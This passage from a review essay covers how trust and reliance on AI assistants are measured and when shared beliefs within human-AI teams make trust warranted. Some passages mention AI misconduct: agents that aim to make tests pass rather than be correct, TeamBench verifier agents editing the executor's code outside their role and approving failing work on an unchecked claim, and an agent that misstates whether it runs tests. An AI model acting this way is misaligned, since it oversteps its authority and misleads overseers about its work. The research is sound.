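The framework also assumes that the person can form her own judgement of each case and that she consults the AI's advice before deciding. The measurement is inaccurate for someone who copies the AI without thinking or never looks at its advice. The final choice must also be between the person's answer and the AI's. This suits a verdict on whether to merge a change, but not an estimate of how many days a job will take, where people can settle on a number in between. One cannot tell from a large discrimination loss whether someone misjudges the AI or herself.

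When Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, the distinction changed how one would respond to the results. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the reduction came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Telling them how accurate the AI was overall would not have helped much, because they needed to know which questions it tended to get wrong.

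The two-step procedure, in which people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, may change the reliance that researchers want to measure. In another reanalysis, of an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw the AI's answer from the start.

### A running estimate of the gap

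People who work with an AI for months would need a measure that can be taken during the work. In *CRiDiT* (short for Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust), Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that calculates such a measure at every step. The software subtracts M, an estimate of the AI's trustworthiness, from H, an estimate of the person's trust, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of zero corresponds to appropriate trust as Mehrotra and colleagues define it.

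If the gap is above a threshold, the software classifies the person as overtrusting and displays the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If the gap is equally far below zero, the software classifies the person as undertrusting and displays a message that the system generally performs well and can be relied on. The threshold is lower for riskier tasks: 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. The classification also determines what kind of extra instruction the language model receives, such as to correct a flaw or explain its limits.

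H starts from a questionnaire. After that, about 85 percent of its weight comes from whether the person accepts the AI's answers, and the rest comes from ratings. H therefore measures reliance as well as trust.

M has a weaker basis. It starts at 0.925, the language model's score on a general benchmark called MMLU. It then changes only when a hidden observer, who also plants flaws in some of the answers, records a good or bad event and how serious it is. M therefore reflects the researchers' judgement rather than the quality of the AI's answers.

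Ding and colleagues tried the system with 15 people over 144 steps. Every session began in the undertrust category, because people's initial trust averaged 0.658 and M was 0.925 before anyone had asked a question. This classification would encourage a user to rely on the AI more because of a test that had little to do with her task. Ding and colleagues conclude that M should start from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or that the software should wait until it has enough evidence before classifying trust.

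The thresholds did not work as planned either. The gap exceeded them on 103 of the 144 steps, and legal tasks, which had the strictest threshold, triggered proportionally the fewest interventions. The overtrust warning alone left H unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the AI's answers narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust, but only by raising M, and H rose as well in three of them. Ding and colleagues meant the trial as a test of the software, and it doesn't show whether the interventions improve people's trust, because the observer chose when to intervene and there was no comparison group.

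### Changing the AI's reliability

To test whether trust is warranted, researchers have to vary the AI's reliability and see whether people's trust changes with it. A gap of zero does not show that trust is warranted.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind. People first answered 30 hard questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. Students in a trial run got 47 percent of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group, an AI adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. The fifth conversation showed how far people would still follow the adviser.

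When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI in 67 percent of cases if it had always been right and in 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent. The AI's record made no reliable difference to whether these people followed it, even though they had exchanged arguments with it, so by the causal definition their trust was not warranted. Feedback worked mainly by lowering trust in bad advisers, since reliance on the AI tended to start high.

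This is the most direct measure, but an experiment can test only a few levels of reliability. People who notice the difference between an AI that is always right and one that is always wrong might not notice a fall in accuracy from 90 to 60 percent, which is what Ruth had to detect. The result also depends on how soon people find out they were wrong. A developer whose code crashes finds out within minutes, but if she takes bad advice on how to organise a database, she may not find out for a year.

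### When stated trust and behaviour differ

People's answers on questionnaires are somewhat related to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how often people followed the AI's advice and their scores on a scale of trust and intended reliance, so the scores accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in that behavior. The correlation in Robinette's maze experiment was much higher, at 0.745.

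In the hotel review experiment, people who reported more trust had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, so they were more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. The highlighting made people more willing to accept correct advice but barely changed their average trust score, which was 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without it. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire would have missed this effect.

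Beliefs can also change without much effect on behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought people's confidence in it closer to its actual reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing its invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They had high trust in human experts but relied on them little, partly because of social barriers to approaching them. This was a small interview study, but it gives a plausible reason for the mismatch: people may turn to an AI because it is easy to ask.

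Higher trust scores alone are weak evidence that people rely on an AI any better, and greater reliance alone is weak evidence that they trust it more. Suppose a training session raises a team's average trust in its AI from 4 to 5 out of 7. If the team had been rejecting the AI's good work, the training has probably helped, but if it had been accepting bad work, the training may have made things worse. Most of the behavioural evidence also comes from a narrow setting. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and in all of them the AI gave advice and a person made the decision. Teammates who divide up the work may behave differently.

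## Which beliefs do teammates need to share, and how do these make trust warranted?

When teammates divide up work, each has to decide what to leave to the others before seeing what they produce. Ruth, for example, decides whether to give her coding agent a job based on what she believes about the agent. If Daniel assigns the next job, the result depends on what he believes. Researchers have studied such beliefs as shared mental models.

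### Models of the task and of the team

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. Mental models are simpler than the things they describe, and a wrong one can last for years if it does no obvious harm. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a research review, cites Donald Norman's example of people who clear a calculator many more times than they need to. Their sums come out right, so they have no reason to suspect they misunderstand the calculator.

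Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) applied the idea to teams in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*. They proposed that if members have similar models of their task and of one another, each can predict what the others will need and do, so the team performs better. Each member may have up to four models. The task model covers procedures and possible outcomes. The equipment model covers technical systems and how they work. The team model covers what teammates are like, including their tendencies and beliefs. The team interaction model covers their roles and how they communicate. Later researchers often reduce the four to two, a model of the task and a model of the team.

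An AI agent can belong in more than one of these models. Ruth's model of the equipment includes it as a tool, and her model of the team includes it as a teammate. The agent also needs some record of her role and plans. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) say an agent "understands" part of the work, but they mean only the representations it keeps and the actions it produces. We can speak of an agent's beliefs in the same limited sense.

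### Five beliefs that bear on trust

Deciding how far to trust a teammate requires beliefs about what it can do, in what conditions it fails, what it is trying to do, what it is authorized to do, and what it believes about the other teammates.

Beliefs about what a teammate can do go together with beliefs about when it fails. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly use generative AI at work. One was delighted with how the AI improved the language of texts whose content was already clear, but said it always got something wrong on scientific facts.

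Beliefs about a teammate's aims affect different decisions from beliefs about its ability. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on human collaborators which found that people delegate tasks to partners mainly because they think them competent, but share information based more on whether they think them well-meaning and honest. People usually keep relying on a capable partner who makes occasional mistakes, but withdraw quickly if they infer deception or a conflicting aim. With a coding agent, a conflict of aims can stay hidden for a long time. An agent that tries to make the tests pass will usually write much the same code as one that tries to make the refunds correct, but their code will differ when a test is hard to pass honestly.

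An agent may also act outside its authority. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents separate roles in a team. A planner read the requirements, an executor wrote the code, and a verifier decided whether the result was acceptable. In some runs only written instructions set these roles, and in others the operating system enforced them. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when they had only instructions and 72 times under enforcement. The teams completed about the same share of tasks either way, so someone looking only at the results would not have noticed verifiers overstepping their role. If Ruth wants her agent to stay out of the login system, she should know whether it lacks access or has only been told to keep out.

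Teammates also need to know what the others believe about them, because each leaves some things for the others to do. Ruth may skip the tests because she believes the agent runs them, while the agent's instructions were written on the assumption that she does. In the interviews by Meske and colleagues, people came to know what the AI was good at, but the AI recognised their expertise only temporarily. Lewis and colleagues argue that a system should model its human partner's beliefs, so that it can notice and supply information the partner is missing.

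### Knowing who knows what

Teammates can share a mental model without each knowing everything. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, describe a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who operates the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works, but should understand when crucial flight information is missing from the radar display, so as to pass that information on to the officer.

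Psychologists use the term "transactive memory" for a group's knowledge of who knows what. Chen and colleagues point out that developers often specialise in different parts of a program. Such specialists work well together if each knows whom to ask about what. Lindley and colleagues add that members should know whom to rely on under which conditions. Members may even disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate.

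Their beliefs do have to be compatible, though researchers have defined that word imprecisely, according to *Compatibility in Team Cognition and Individuals' Decisions in Team Performance*. A workable test comes from Jonker and colleagues, who treat mental models as shared if they give teammates compatible expectations. If Ruth expects the agent to rename a database column tonight and Daniel expects the old name to last until Friday, their models are incompatible on this point, however much else they both know.

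Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies team knowledge, proposed several ways of scoring a team of specialists, including testing members on their own roles, testing them on each other's roles, and checking that at least one member knows each important fact. A team can do well on the last measure without trusting its AI appropriately. Suppose Ruth knows that the agent fails on the old refund code, but Daniel, who assigns the jobs, doesn't. Someone on the team knows the important fact, but Daniel still gives the agent the refund job. He needs to know that the agent fails there, or that he should ask Ruth, but he doesn't need to know why it fails.

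### What the right belief is worth

Suppose half of the shop's coding jobs are small fixes (type A) and half are changes to the old refund code (type B). The agent gets 95 percent of type A jobs and 55 percent of type B jobs right, so it averages 75 percent. Ruth gets 75 percent of each type right.

Let a be the share of type A jobs that the team gives to the agent and b the share of type B jobs. Ruth does the rest. The team's success rate, in percent, is

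½[95a + 75(1 − a)] + ½[55b + 75(1 − b)] = 75 + 10(a − b).

Giving the agent more type A work raises the score, and giving it more type B work lowers the score by the same amount. If the team knows only that the agent averages 75 percent, it has no reason to treat the two types differently, so a equals b and the team scores 75 percent whether the agent does all, half or none of the work. The table shows what happens when people have beliefs about the two types.

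| What the team believes | Who does type A | Who does type B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent averages 75%, and nothing more | Either | Either | 75% |
| The agent is better at A (true) | Agent | Ruth | 85% |
| The agent is better at B (false, but all agree) | Ruth | Agent | 65% |
| Ruth holds the true belief and Daniel the false one, and each assigns half the jobs | Half each | Half each | 75% |

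Suppose the people with the false belief have the agent's two success rates swapped. They still correctly expect it to average 75 percent, as everyone else does. If a questionnaire measured only how often people expect the agent to succeed, their trust would therefore look perfectly accurate, both in a team that scores 65 percent and in one that scores 85. Accurate average trust is not enough to divide the work well. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how far a person's trust reflects the abilities of a machine's separate functions rather than those of the machine as a whole.

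The amount of reliance does not reveal the problem either, because both teams give the agent exactly half of the work.

The team that agrees on the false belief expects the agent to get 95 percent of the refund jobs right, but it gets only 55 percent right. Everyone on the team overtrusts it on those jobs by 40 percentage points, so no one objects. Ruth and Daniel disagree, and they do ten percentage points better because half of their jobs go to the right place. Their disagreement also gives them a reason to check the record.

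Knowing the agent's strengths adds 10 points here only because they differ from Ruth's. If the agent got 75 percent of both types right, no belief about the agent could improve the score. Meske and colleagues cite Fügener and others, who name three conditions for successful collaboration: the partners must have complementary skills, recognise this, and have efficient rules for delegating. The rules depend on telling the types of job apart. A team that knows the agent is better at type A, but sorts only 80 percent of jobs of each type correctly, has an a of 0.8 and a b of 0.2, and scores 81 percent.

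People can learn when an AI is reliable by watching it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament in which experienced players chose AI teammates known only by nicknames. An AI could answer some questions by itself, at the risk of losing points for the team, but the players could mute it for the rest of a game. They muted AIs less when the AIs had recently been accurate, and up to 30 percent more on topics where the AIs were weaker, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout. They got 79 percent of the extra points available to someone who knew in advance what each AI would do.

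### Agreement and accuracy

Lewis and colleagues define mutual trust as the shared belief that team members will "perform their roles and protect the interests of their teammates". This covers both members' abilities and their intentions. But members can share the belief when it is false, so a team can have mutual trust in this sense and still overtrust its AI. In the chapter's experiments, individuals tried to interpret and predict the moves of a program that played Pac-Man, so the chapter does not test shared beliefs in teams.

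Researchers disagree about whether accuracy is part of a shared mental model. Jonker and colleagues count two models as shared to the extent that they give the same answers to the same questions. Ten years earlier, Cooke had pointed out that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong", as the review of shared mental models in human-AI teams recalls. Some of the early evidence for shared models comes from tests of accuracy. In a 1952 study that Stout and colleagues describe, members of bomber crews took an exam on the duties of seven other crew members, in which shared wrong answers would have lowered a crew's score. The crews that scored higher also received better ratings for effectiveness.

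Agreement has value of its own. In experiments such as those in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), teams whose members had more similar mental models also had better teamwork. Agreement is all that matters for conventions. If everyone in a corridor passes on the right, nobody collides, and passing on the left would work as well. Similarly, if Ruth and Daniel both believe that she reviews all changes to the login system, their agreement makes it true. But they cannot make the agent good at refund code by agreeing that it is.

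This difference matters most when a belief concerns a machine that nobody is watching. Stout and colleagues recount how, in December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 became preoccupied with a faulty indicator light for the landing gear and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft crashed into the Florida Everglades. The crew members presumably all believed that the autopilot was still flying the plane, so they would have scored perfectly on a measure of agreement even though their belief was false.

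People may also examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). For some questions in the trivia tournament, each team made its own guess, looked at suggestions from two AIs and then chose a final answer. When one AI repeated the team's wrong guess, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks.

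Agreement between teammates is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two AI reviewers judge whether a change is safe, and each is right 75 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in about 56 percent of cases and both are wrong in about 6 percent, so when they agree, they are right 90 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right only 75 percent of the time, so the second review adds no information.

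Teammates can end up with the same mistakes by copying each other. In *TeamBench*, the verifiers approved 49 percent of the submissions that failed an automatic check of the requirements. Kim and colleagues report 22 percent when they also count the many runs in which the verifier gave no verdict. In some of the approvals, the verifier had repeated, without checking, the executor's claim that the work was finished.

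AI models can also make the same mistakes without communicating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A team that replaces its AIs with more accurate ones can therefore expect fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may go unnoticed because the AIs agree.

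A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. Weaker models can outvote a better one even if their errors are unrelated, but here the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

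On some tasks, though, agreement among AIs is good evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families never all agreed on a wrong answer to any of 530 mathematics problems, but did on 6 of 198 hard science questions. On one of those six, all four gave a reaction's energy release per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. A fifth model that followed the same convention would not have exposed the mistake.

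### From evidence to reliance

Under the causal definition, trust is warranted only if the agent's trustworthiness affects it. Beliefs connect trustworthiness to trust. In Lee and See's sequence, information leads to beliefs, which lead to trust and then to reliance.

In a team, this sequence can pass through several people. Suppose Daniel stops judging the agent by its fluent summaries and adopts the opinion of Ruth, who counts its successes. If the agent gets worse, her count falls and his trust falls with it, so his trust is warranted even though he has no evidence of his own. But if Ruth stops counting and adopts Daniel's opinion, they will still agree, and neither will notice when the agent gets worse. Shared beliefs can make a whole team's trust warranted as long as someone the others rely on still checks the agent's work.

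The sequence can fail at the first step if the available evidence does not reflect the agent's ability. If people discover mistakes in the refund code only at the end of the financial year, then until that point the agent will seem better at refund jobs than it is. People may also fail to look for evidence. In a small study in *TeamBench*, people who worked with AI agents often ended up approving the work quickly.

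Even good evidence can lead to a useless belief. Suppose Ruth has seen the agent do only small fixes and Daniel has seen it do only refund jobs. She says it succeeds 95 percent of the time, and he says 55 percent. Both are right about what they have seen, but if neither mentions the type of job, each will think the other is mistaken. They may settle on 75 percent, which is correct on average but doesn't help them decide who should get the next job. They would do better to ask why they disagree. But Chen and colleagues note that groups of people tend to discuss what all the members already know and neglect what only one of them knows.

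A correct belief may also have little effect on trust. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. They cite several studies in which trust changed substantially with a machine's capability for some people but relatively little for others. Someone whose trust has low resolution may know both of the agent's success rates and still feel almost equally comfortable giving it either type of job.

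Lack of time and other obstacles can keep anyone from acting on their trust, but in a team, the person whose trust is appropriate may also not be the one who decides. If a manager has set up the system to send every refund job to the agent, Ruth's distrust of the agent on refunds doesn't affect how they are handled.

The jobs a team gives the agent also determine what evidence it sees next. The team that has the agent's strengths backwards gives it only refund jobs. It will soon see the agent fail on nearly half of them and, if it keeps count, will stop assigning them. But it still believes that the agent is bad at small fixes, so it now gives the agent nothing and scores 75 percent. It will never reach 85 percent unless someone tries the agent on a few small fixes. Overtrust tends to produce evidence against itself, at least when failures are visible, but undertrust can last indefinitely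 because a team learns nothing about work it never hands over.

Accurate beliefs can go out of date too. Lindley and colleagues observe that plans, roles and other records of the work may stay in place while their significance changes, so giving everyone the same information does not ensure that they understand it the same way. Suppose the shop's developers correctly note that the agent is better at small fixes, and then an update swaps its two success rates. The agent's average is still 75 percent, but if everyone keeps following the note, the team's score falls from 85 to 65 percent, even though its members agree as fully as before.

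## Do teams with more shared understanding trust and perform better?

All-human teams whose members have similar mental models tend to work together better, and many researchers expect the same of teams that include an AI. There is little evidence for this, as few experiments on human-AI teams have compared what the members believe. More often, researchers ask people whether they feel that they and the AI understand each other, or study how well one person learns what an AI gets wrong.

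### Teams that include an AI

*Let's Think Together!* (Schelble et al., 2022) compared all-human teams of three with three-member teams that included one or two AIs. The teams played NeoCITIES, an emergency-response simulation in which members must coordinate to share scarce resources within a set time. Both kinds of team developed a common understanding gradually, and communication sped this up. Talking about actions and stating shared goals particularly helped the human-AI teams. But people in those teams trusted their AI teammates less and felt that the team had less of a common understanding. Their mental models were similar in some teams but not in others.

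Less trust therefore went together with a weaker sense of shared understanding, but the experiment varied who was on the team, not how much the members understood each other, so having an AI on the team may have lowered each separately. The review *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

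Lower trust does not necessarily mean worse performance. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) reported an earlier NeoCITIES experiment in which all-human teams performed worse than mixed human-AI teams. The shared understanding people perceived in their team did not predict its performance. If the AI teammates in the 2022 experiment were as useful as those in the 2021 one, people may have trusted them too little.

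People's sense of common understanding can also change when their actual agreement does not. *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* found that believing a teammate was artificial changed how much common understanding people perceived, but did not significantly affect how similar the team members' mental models were. A team that scores low on a questionnaire about shared understanding may therefore agree as much as a team that scores high.

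Another NeoCITIES experiment, *I See You*, varied how much location information team members had. With more of it, mental models tended to be more similar in human-agent teams and less similar in all-human teams, though neither trend was conclusive by itself. The teams with more than one agent performed best.

### Shared understanding as people report it

Some of the highest correlations between shared understanding and trust come from *The impact of multimodal communication on a shared mental model* (Hanna and Richards, 2018). The study paired people with Charlie, an animated scientist who followed a fixed program and was far simpler than today's AI agents. The person and Charlie took turns choosing where to build a fence around a virtual animal. Charlie recommended a spot on each of the person's turns. The person could accept or refuse the recommendation, and could build somewhere else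 even after accepting it.

The correlations come from a group of 20 school students aged 13 and 14, five of whom did not complete the survey. Students who reported a better shared understanding of the task also reported more trust in Charlie (a correlation of 0.825), as did those who reported a better shared understanding of the team (0.691). Trust correlated with commitment to the task (0.971), and commitment correlated with team performance (0.941).

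All these figures compare answers to the same survey. It measured shared understanding by asking students whether they agreed with statements such as "Charlie and I worked well together", and performance by asking how satisfied they were with the team's work. A student who liked Charlie would probably have answered all of these questions favorably, whether or not she and Charlie had the same plan. Two five-question scales that correlate at 0.971 probably measure much the same impression.

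The game also recorded that, over four rounds, the share of Charlie's requests that people accepted rose from 33 to 57 percent, and people kept their promises more often. The first round took about 43 percent of the total time and the last only 10 percent. Hanna and Richards see this as trust, commitment and performance growing together. But people were also getting used to the game, and from the second round on they had only two spots to choose from. Accepting more requests is a sign of appropriate trust only if the requests were good.

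Trust may also make people feel that they share more understanding with an AI teammate. *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams* examined which features of an AI teammate lead people to perceive a shared understanding. Much of the features' effect came through people's attitudes towards the AI, and people with more positive attitudes perceived more shared understanding.

### Learning when to override an AI

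Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, inferred people's beliefs from their choices rather than from questionnaires. They hired 25 online workers for each version of a game about spotting defective objects on an assembly line. A simulated AI called Marvin gave a verdict on each object, and the worker could either accept it or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing. Defects were assigned at random, so workers could learn when Marvin was likely to be wrong but not how to spot defects themselves.

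If Marvin has a probability p of being right about an object, accepting his verdict earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents.

A worker can expect to earn money by accepting a recommendation from Marvin, the AI, only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. Suppose Marvin is right 80 percent of the time. If the worker knows only this average, she can expect to earn nothing, whatever she does. If she knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong, she earns 4 cents on each of the others, or $3.20 per 100 objects.

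Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern, and workers scored higher when the pattern was simpler. With a simple pattern, Marvin might fail on every red square, and with a more complex one, on small circles as well. One worker's Marvin failed on all small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out that colour did not matter only after further mistakes.

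Workers also found it harder to learn when to trust Marvin when his failures were less consistent. In some versions, he failed on only 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fitted the pattern and was right about all the others. Workers still made better choices over time. In another version, he failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 percent of those that did not, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half. These workers also had less reason to learn the pattern, because accepting Marvin's verdict on objects outside it earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4.

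Bansal and colleagues experimentally changed the AI's pattern of errors and measured whether people relied on it in the right cases. They conclude that teams can perform differently even when their AIs are equally accurate. However, they dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, which probably also removed some who tried and never found the pattern. The AI's errors were also designed to be easy to describe, whereas a real agent may fail on refund code for reasons that nobody can put in a sentence. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

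People's knowledge of an AI can also go out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), an update that made the AI more accurate lowered the team's score if the update introduced errors where workers had learned to trust the AI.

People who know how an AI fails can work around the fault instead of overriding the AI. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which people could switch an AI on or off. The researchers gave the AI hidden faults. One version stopped fighting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this fault could lure the enemies out of that corner and keep the AI on. In the study, people with better mental models of the AI made better choices about when to use it.

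That finding is a correlation, and people who understood the AI may have been better players to begin with. The same doubt applies to *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, in which people who won more often estimated their AI partner's abilities more accurately. Accurate beliefs may have helped them win, or skilled players may have been better at both winning and judging the AI.

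### How accurate people's beliefs are

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked people directly what they expected of an AI. In January 2023, they had 203 online workers each answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so better performance would not explain any higher expectations of the AI.

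A third of the workers never learned the real scores. On average, they guessed that an AI would score 3.0 points higher than they had, and another person 0.8 points higher. The rest saw the real scores after every set, and their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets, then changed little. At the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. The difference was about 0.2 points for less accurate partners.

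To find out what lay behind these guesses, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form,

score = f(a − d),

where a is the student's ability, d is the difficulty of the questions, and f turns the difference into a score, with some random variation. Given the scores of many students on many sets of questions, one can work backwards to a and d. Kelly and colleagues entered people's guesses about their partner in place of real scores. The a they recovered was the ability that people believed the partner to have, and the d was how hard they believed the questions were for it.

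The researchers then compared a version of the model in which people credited the AI with a single ability to one in which they credited it with a separate ability for each topic. The second was better at predicting guesses that the researchers had held back, so people did form some idea of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But they thought an AI's abilities were much more closely related than a person's, although the real scores varied between topics in nearly the same way for both. When a weak AI did worse overall than people expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including video games and mathematics, where their first estimates had already been too low. A team that reasons this way may stop giving its AI jobs that it does well, even as the team's estimate of the AI's average performance becomes more accurate.

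Kelly and colleagues measured the accuracy of beliefs, not trust or reliance. The size of the error also reflects the models available at the time, since someone who expects today's best models to beat her at trivia will usually be right. But when people do expect too much at first, falling trust can be a good sign. Schmutz and colleagues report that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people initially overestimate them.

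### Does aligning beliefs make trust more appropriate?

If beliefs shape trust, changing what people know about an AI should change how they rely on it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, depending on the group. People then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The rules made it sensible to bid what they thought this chance was worth.

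People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Someone who was indifferent to risk and expected the AI to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. Bids therefore fell as failures increased, but by much less than that person's would have. Some of this caution was reasonable, because ten attempts are not much evidence and people had to write their own instructions for the AI. Whether the AI had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

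Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, came closer to manipulating shared understanding. Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from an "AI Mission Computer" whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Everyone saw charts of the planned descent. Some also saw the conditions the computer had supposedly considered (satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle). In the first experiment, with 90 people, the computer was always right. In the second, also with 90, it was right 60 percent of the time and failed in particular weather, which participants had to discover themselves.

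In the second experiment, people who had seen the conditions agreed less often with the computer's wrong advice. Their average agreement with it fell towards 40 percent (p = 0.0006), while their agreement with correct advice tended to rise, so their reliance became more appropriate. Srivastava and colleagues say that the technique calibrated trust, but their evidence for this comes from people's behaviour. People's ratings of their trust in the computer's abilities did not differ significantly between those who had seen the conditions and those who had not.

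They also treat how often the person's verdict matches the computer's as a rough measure of shared awareness. When the computer is right 60 percent of the time, they consider 60 percent agreement ideal. But a person can reach that figure while accepting some of the computer's wrong verdicts and rejecting some of its correct ones.

It is also unclear whether people's beliefs about the computer caused the improvement, because the extra information was about Mars. A participant who sees a dust storm over the landing site can call off the landing without knowing when the computer fails.

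*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested the effect of telling people how well an AI performed on particular groups of cases, much as Ruth might tell Daniel that the agent is good at small fixes and bad at refund code. These descriptions could help people notice the AI's failures and lead them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. This is more direct evidence that accurate beliefs about an AI improve reliance, although each person worked alone with an AI adviser.

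The table lists what the main experiments varied and measured.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Schelble and colleagues | Number of AIs on the team | Similarity of mental models, perceived common understanding, amount of trust |
| Hanna and Richards | Nothing, for the correlations | Perceived shared understanding, amount of trust and reliance |
| Bansal and colleagues | Pattern of the AI's errors | Whether people relied on the AI in the right cases |
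| Kelly and colleagues | Human or AI partner, its accuracy, and feedback | Accuracy of beliefs about ability |
| Anthis and colleagues | Number of errors, and on which tasks | Amount of reliance |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Information about the task, and the AI's accuracy | Agreement with right and wrong advice, amount of trust |

None of these experiments aligned several teammates' beliefs and then tested whether the team's trust matched what the AI could do. There is better evidence that an individual with more accurate knowledge relies on an AI more appropriately. It is not yet known whether agreement between teammates helps further.

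To find out, researchers would have to vary agreement and accuracy separately. They could give the members of each team either the same true description of an agent, the same false one, or conflicting ones. They could then make the agent perform worse and see which teams noticed. Teams given the same false description might well report high trust and a strong sense of shared understanding, so a questionnaire alone would make them look successful.

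### What counts as the AI's own mental model?

Researchers can study agreement between people by giving them the same test. They often map how each person connects the main concepts of the work, then compare that map with a teammate's to measure agreement and with a reference map to measure accuracy.

Even with people, measuring shared understanding is inexact. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, and that asking may change the answer. Asking how trustworthy an AI is, for example, may make people more sceptical of it. Watching what people do avoids this problem, but workload, stress and tiredness also affect behaviour.

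When a teammate is an AI, it is unclear what to test. The review argues that the person and the AI each need a model of the team, but it finds that researchers have neither consistent terms for these models nor effective ways to measure them. Srivastava and colleagues say that so few studies have measured shared models in these teams partly because an AI's mental model is hard to define. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes an experiment with all-human and mixed teams in which researchers could not evaluate the agents' mental models, which limited what they could learn about the teams' thinking.

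Researchers could read a simple agent's mental model from its program. Charlie's, for example, always chose the nearest available spot. For a modern coding agent, they could use its saved notes, its answers or its behaviour, and these may conflict. Suppose the agent has saved a note that Ruth runs the tests, but when she asks, it tells her that it runs them. In practice, it runs them only if the request mentions tests. If Ruth believes that the agent always runs the tests, her belief matches its answer but neither its notes nor its behaviour. A researcher who compared her answers with the agent's would find a shared mental model, but the shop would still release untested code when a request didn't mention tests.

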